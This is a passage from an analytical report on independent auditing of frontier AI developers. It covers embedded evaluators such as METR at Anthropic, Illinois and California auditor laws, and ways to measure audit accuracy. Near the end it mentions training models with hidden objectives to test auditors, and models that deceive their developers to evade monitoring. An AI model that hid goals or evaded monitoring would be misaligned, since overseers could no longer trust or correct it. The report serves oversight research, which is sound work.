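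Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said in the letter they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI's new model designs. They also wrote that Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive about it.

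Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. An employee can care about safety and still break a reasonable confidentiality rule, and a company can use such a rule as a pretext for firing someone. The dismissals could make audits of OpenAI less accurate whichever account is true. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, so this is weak evidence of how most staff felt. But if he is right, evaluators will hear less from the people who know where the problems are.

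OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside assessors. All three researchers later criticised the November pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The limits on whom Apollo can interview may have one benefit, since employees whom OpenAI has authorised to speak have less reason to fear dismissal for doing so, but the limits don't protect other employees.

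### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges published his criticism on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay and a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR. He objected to METR's personal and financial ties. He also argued that METR was too small to check a company with thousands of employees and had no authority because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. He concluded that METR could not be a meaningful check.

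The terms announced in October address some of these concerns. METR takes no payment for the work, Anthropic can't veto its findings, and METR can disclose redactions. METR (2026) has also publicly criticised Anthropic, first over the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and later over the company's account of how fast its research was accelerating. METR would have had little reason to publish either criticism if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

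METR's small staff is a more lasting problem. It had about 35 employees according to Gyges, and fewer than 50 full-time staff according to CNBC. The six people at Anthropic are therefore a large part of its workforce, and placing similar teams at four developers would require 24. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed.

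METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer one main question. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for roughly ten investigations of that size if they did nothing else. Those investigations could be a valuable check on carefully chosen questions, such as whether Anthropic ran the tests its policy required, but they would not be an audit of the whole company and could easily miss problems outside those questions.

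Gyges's conclusion is therefore too strong, but his objections justify a narrower one. METR can expose errors in what Anthropic lets it examine, but it can't provide assurance about the rest, and its right to publish doesn't let it force Anthropic to correct an error.

### Whether evaluators identify with developers

No known study has measured how strongly AI evaluators identify with the companies they assess. Evidence about the evaluators consists of disclosed ties, contracts, and reports whose accuracy outsiders can't fully check.

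Research on accountants, bank supervisors and people who feel close to one another gives good reason to worry about ties between evaluators and AI developers, but it can't show that a particular METR report is wrong. Nor does a tie prove bias, since an evaluator with a close friend at Anthropic may be especially careful to seem fair, or may know from the friend where to look.

An evaluator that publishes critical reports can still be biased. Evaluators who identify with a company might report its smaller faults and leave out a worse one, or describe a serious fault gently. A critical report can also be inaccurate. METR's mission includes warning the public about loss of control over AI, so a finding that AI research is speeding up fits its concerns, even if it embarrasses Anthropic. METR staff might identify more with people worried about AI than with any developer, in which case their likely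 errors would include false alarms as well as missed problems.

Researchers could adapt Bamber and Iyer's questionnaire for accountants. They could ask evaluators how strongly they identify with a company before they start working inside it and again six months later, and compare them with colleagues who stayed outside. But a team of six is too small for reliable statistics, and its members would know that others might guess which answers were theirs. A study would need to include evaluators from several organisations. To find out whether identification reduced accuracy, it would also need a second team to examine some of the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions.

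### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision in his essay as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced the METR team. In both arrangements, outsiders work inside the organisation and see its internal records. They differ in what happens when the examiner and the organisation disagree.

Bank examiners work for public agencies and have legal powers, and a poor rating from them costs a bank money. METR can describe a problem publicly, but Anthropic decides whether to fix it. However, METR can tell the public things that a bank examiner could not, because examiners normally keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. This makes an embedded evaluator more useful to outside readers, provided the redactions leave them enough evidence to judge.

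Krell welcomed METR's access as a real step but argued that the comparison with bank examination works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. Examiners can also compare a bank's methods with long-established rules. METR has to work out how to measure some of the risks while assessing them, so it needs more time for each question than a bank examiner does.

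Reuters' account of METR's agreement mentions no limit on how long METR's staff can stay at Anthropic. Over several years, the six METR staff could become attached to Anthropic's employees, so rotation might eventually help. In the first months, their unfamiliarity with the company is probably the larger problem. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI leaves little time for friendships to form, but also little time to learn how OpenAI works. If each pilot used a new team, each team would make a newcomer's mistakes.

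The most important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and can end the arrangement. A US bank can, however, influence which agency supervises it through its choice of charter. The White House accord does not specify how outside reviews of AI developers should work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The New York Fed's examiners were sometimes deferential even though Goldman Sachs could not dismiss them, so legal authority alone would not make METR's staff objective, but lacking it gives them another reason to be cautious.

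Expelling METR after a critical report would harm Anthropic, because journalists and competitors would notice. Anthropic could more easily restrict the evaluators, for example by leaving them out of meetings or answering their requests slowly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to let evaluators disclose limits on their access as well as redactions. That would let evaluators reveal such restrictions, but only the ones they noticed.

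## Requirements for AI auditors compared with the evidence

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. From 2028 an Illinois law will require large developers to have an audit every year, and two California laws will regulate the auditors. The European Union's code of practice and the White House accord also call for outside evaluation.

| Instrument | What it provides | Whom it binds | Date of effect |
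|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Large AI developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A compulsory registry and rules of conduct | AI auditors | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | State recognition of expert auditors | Only auditors that seek recognition | State must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Companies that sign it | Published July 2025 |
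| White House accord | Outside assessment of safety controls | Nobody | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### Illinois's annual audits

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor to check that it complies. Comparable laws in California and New York don't require an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

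The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This requirement applies to the audit firm, while the evidence from factories is about the individual auditors it sends. A firm with a good AI group could meet the requirement and still send a team that knows little about what it is auditing. The audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, so readers can at least look them up.

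Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. The developer still chooses the auditor and can switch the next year. A ban on fees that depend on results would probably have changed little in Gujarat, where plants could reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

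The developer partly sets the standard it is audited against, because it decides which capabilities its framework treats as dangerous and what precautions they require. An auditor could therefore be accurate in reporting that a company had followed its framework, even if the framework was lax. The trade association for carbon-offset auditors made a similar point when it said that its members only check projects against the registry's rules.

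The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as confidentiality allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, whereas Brundage and colleagues want some regulators to see the full report.

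The act forbids developers to punish safety staff for telling state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger. The auditor is not on that list, so an engineer who told only the auditor might have to rely on other laws for protection. The dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI shows why employees might worry about this.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

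### California's two laws on auditors

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the state first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because California requires large developers to have one. Measuring how fast a company's research is accelerating probably would not count.

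The people on the audit team must together have the knowledge and skills the audit needs, including specialised expertise. This fits the evidence better than Illinois's wording does, since it applies to the team itself. The law also bars auditors from:

- having a financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity
- auditing systems or controls that they helped to design or run
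- seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit
- assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.

The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's access, but it goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Accountants and accounting firms are exempt from the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards, which cover both only in general terms. PwC's auditors in Shanghai and Seoul were also accountants, and they had not learned to recognise benzene from their profession's standards.

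SB 813 creates a voluntary status for auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the organisation market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to seek an audit and to want its findings to be favourable.

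Critics of AB 1405 doubted that the field was ready for a registry. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called it premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that it would create distrust. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also recorded a software trade group's concern that the field was still developing and audits were costly. Registration could make a weak auditor look reliable, although the state must publish a disclaimer that it does not endorse any auditor. But a registry also lets people report misconduct and lets the state remove an auditor.

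### Two voluntary commitments

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires all developers to evaluate models that pose systemic (large-scale) risks. Signatories also agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models. They can skip this step if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic while few people have the skills, but it also gives developers less reason to help the field grow.

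The White House accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of each company's board is to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

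The quoted terms don't define independence or set a standard of competence. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together. Each signatory could therefore interpret "independent" to suit itself.

### Proposals that go further

Brundage and colleagues want stronger rules on auditor independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new role. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

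Two further recommendations concern audit quality. One is an accreditation programme with specialist endorsements, which could distinguish experts on model behaviour from experts on computer security. The other is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. These organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted it, but they would also face scrutiny from an outside body.

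### What the instruments require and what the evidence supports

| Safeguard | Evidence from other sectors | Instruments that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific training | Moderate: trained factory auditors recorded slightly more violations | None requires particular courses; all except the accord ask for expertise |
| Mixed teams of men and women | Moderate: a consistent result, but from one study of factories | None |
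| Rotation of individuals | Mixed: promising at medical device plants, little effect among US audit partners | None |
| Assignment by someone other than the audited company | Fairly strong, but only in combination with the next two safeguards | None |
| Pay from a common fund | Fairly strong in the same combination | None; Illinois and SB 813 only forbid fees that depend on the result |
| Back-checks | Fairly strong in the same combination | None |
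| Disclosure of ties | Weak: it warns readers but leaves the tie in place | Illinois; SB 813 in part, through annual reports on changes in funding |
| Right to publish | No direct test | No US instrument; Illinois makes the developer publish a redacted report |

None of the instruments requires any of the three safeguards from Gujarat, which have the best evidence. There are practical reasons for this. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, a regulator with experience of the plants and a pollutant that a second team could measure. An AI regulator that assigned auditors at random today would have few to choose from, and some would lack the skills for a particular audit. Even without more auditors, a state could choose among the qualified ones itself, or give the developer no say in whether to reappoint one.

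### Rotation when few people have the skills

Rotation costs more when experts are scarce. Suppose that an embedded team stays at a developer for two years and overlaps with its successors for three months, as resident inspectors at nuclear fuel plants do. Covering 24 months then takes 27 months of staff time, or 12.5% more. If the developer also made departing evaluators wait six months before working at a competitor, and they had nothing else useful to do, the increase would be 37.5%, or 15% with five-year terms. The terms and the six-month wait are invented, but they show how a developer's concern for its secrets can make rotation much more expensive.

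The case for rotating evaluators is in one respect stronger in AI than at a nuclear plant, because developers replace their models within months and much of what a departing evaluator knows about them would soon be out of date anyway. But other knowledge lasts longer, such as which engineer keeps the incident log or which team tends to play down bad results.

A developer and its evaluators could instead keep the team and bring in an outsider for one review a year. The study of medical device recalls supports this, because the risk of a recall rose when the same investigator made consecutive visits but not when someone else had visited in between. Those investigators did not work at the plant every day, so the result may not carry over to embedded teams. Still, an annual outside review requires far fewer people than replacing a team of six, and is probably the better option in the first few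 years.

### One pool of evaluators or several

A single organisation could employ evaluators and send them to every developer. It could reassign evaluators who had grown too close to a developer, and its staff could compare how different developers handle the same problem. No single developer could ruin it by ending a contract. King's experiment with students also suggests that loyalty to a group of auditors can protect against a client's influence.

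The same loyalty could lead everyone in the pool to adopt one outlook and neglect the same risks, with nobody outside the pool having the access to notice. State bank examiners' leniency became visible only because they and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same banks.

A common fund could pay several organisations with different specialities and separate staff. This would keep most of the financial benefit of sharing money and let the organisations check one another's work. Developers would have to trust more outsiders with their secrets, and each organisation would need its own security and legal staff. The arrangement still seems worthwhile, because evaluators who overlook the same problems can't point them out to each other.

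### Former and future employees

A rule against hiring a developer's former staff would exclude evaluators who might judge their friends' work or defend decisions they helped make. Dutch financial supervisors who had worked in the industry were more likely to identify with it. But the rule would also exclude many of the people with the most relevant skills.

California's compromise excludes people for 12 months, and only if they had material responsibility for what the audit covers. A former security engineer could therefore immediately join an audit of the same company's model tests. This keeps much of the expertise available to auditors, although many friendships last longer than a year. An audit firm could go further by sending one company's former staff to audit another. They would bring industry knowledge without judging their old colleagues, but the audited company might suspect them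 of favouring its competitor or worry that they would reveal its secrets.

Evaluators may also go easy on a company they hope to join. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' history of the bill, but the final law only forbids seeking or accepting a job during the audit. The study of American bank examiners found no support for the theory that examiners favour possible employers. This finding is some reason to drop the longer ban, which could also discourage good candidates from becoming auditors. But bank examiners are public officials, and the temptation may be greater for evaluators whose skills AI companies badly want.

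### Two teams, one claim

None of these instruments requires anyone to measure whether an AI audit was accurate. AB 1405 comes closest, because auditors must tell the state the basis for any claim they make about their methods' accuracy, but this doesn't apply to auditors who make no such claim.

A blind double audit would test this directly. Suppose a developer claims to have run every test its framework required before releasing a model. A sponsor that neither the developer nor the evaluators control would choose two teams at random from different organisations. The developer would save a copy of the relevant records so both teams saw the same evidence. The teams would interview staff separately and give their findings to the sponsor without seeing each other's. A third group with the same access would settle any disagreements.

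The sponsor could also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate roughly how many problems both teams missed. The estimate would be too low if the teams had the same outlook, because they would tend to miss the same problems, so the sponsor should not choose both teams from the same pool.

The same design could test whether embedded evaluators lose objectivity. The sponsor would pair an embedded team with visitors and give the visitors the embedded team's background files, but not its conclusions, to reduce the difference in knowledge between them. If the embedded team repeatedly left out problems that both teams had examined, attachment to the company would become a more likely explanation.

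Repeating a few audits would not prove much. If a second team repeated ten randomly chosen audits and found no serious problem that the first team had missed, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 repeats with the same result, the upper limit would be about 10%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because this calculation assumes that the audits are independent of one another and that the second team misses nothing.

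METR's November assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. If each repeat took 32, including four to settle disagreements, ten repeats would take 320 person-weeks, or about seven people for a year. At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, ten repeats would cost $2.8 million and 30 would cost about $8.3 million. By comparison, California officials expected an earlier version of the auditor registry to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Repeats of narrower audits would cost less. Staffing would be a harder problem than funding, because 30 repeats would occupy about 21 evaluators for a year and METR has fewer than 50 staff.

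Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. Insurers have an especially strong interest in accuracy, since a missed problem could cost them money. The second team would also need a right of access. Illinois gives that right only to the auditor the developer has hired, so a developer could refuse to admit anyone else. If the developer had also restricted the first team's notes, the second team would have to start again from the original records. That would cost more but keep the second audit blind to the first.

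### Cheaper tests

A sponsor could also plant faults, as Marks and colleagues did when they trained a model to have a hidden objective. Each team would receive several models, some with a fault and some without, so that the sponsor could count false alarms as well as misses. The sponsor could plant faults in records too, by removing a test result from a copy of the developer's files or adding a former employee to a copy of the list of people with access to the model's weights. Changing only copies would ensure that nobody relies on a false record for real safety work. The developer would need to give the teams access to the models' weights and training data, because the team without them failed in Marks and colleagues' experiment.

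Back-checks would suit claims that a second team can measure again, such as a model's test scores. A sponsor could choose one in five of these claims at random, as in Gujarat, without telling the auditor which. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and the settings that the auditor used, since an updated model might score differently even if the auditor's original score was correct.

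Finally, researchers could compare audits with later safety incidents. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But these reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the state's annual summaries will combine them without naming companies. Only the state agencies could match an incident to an auditor who had given the developer a clean report, and the act does not require them to make that comparison.
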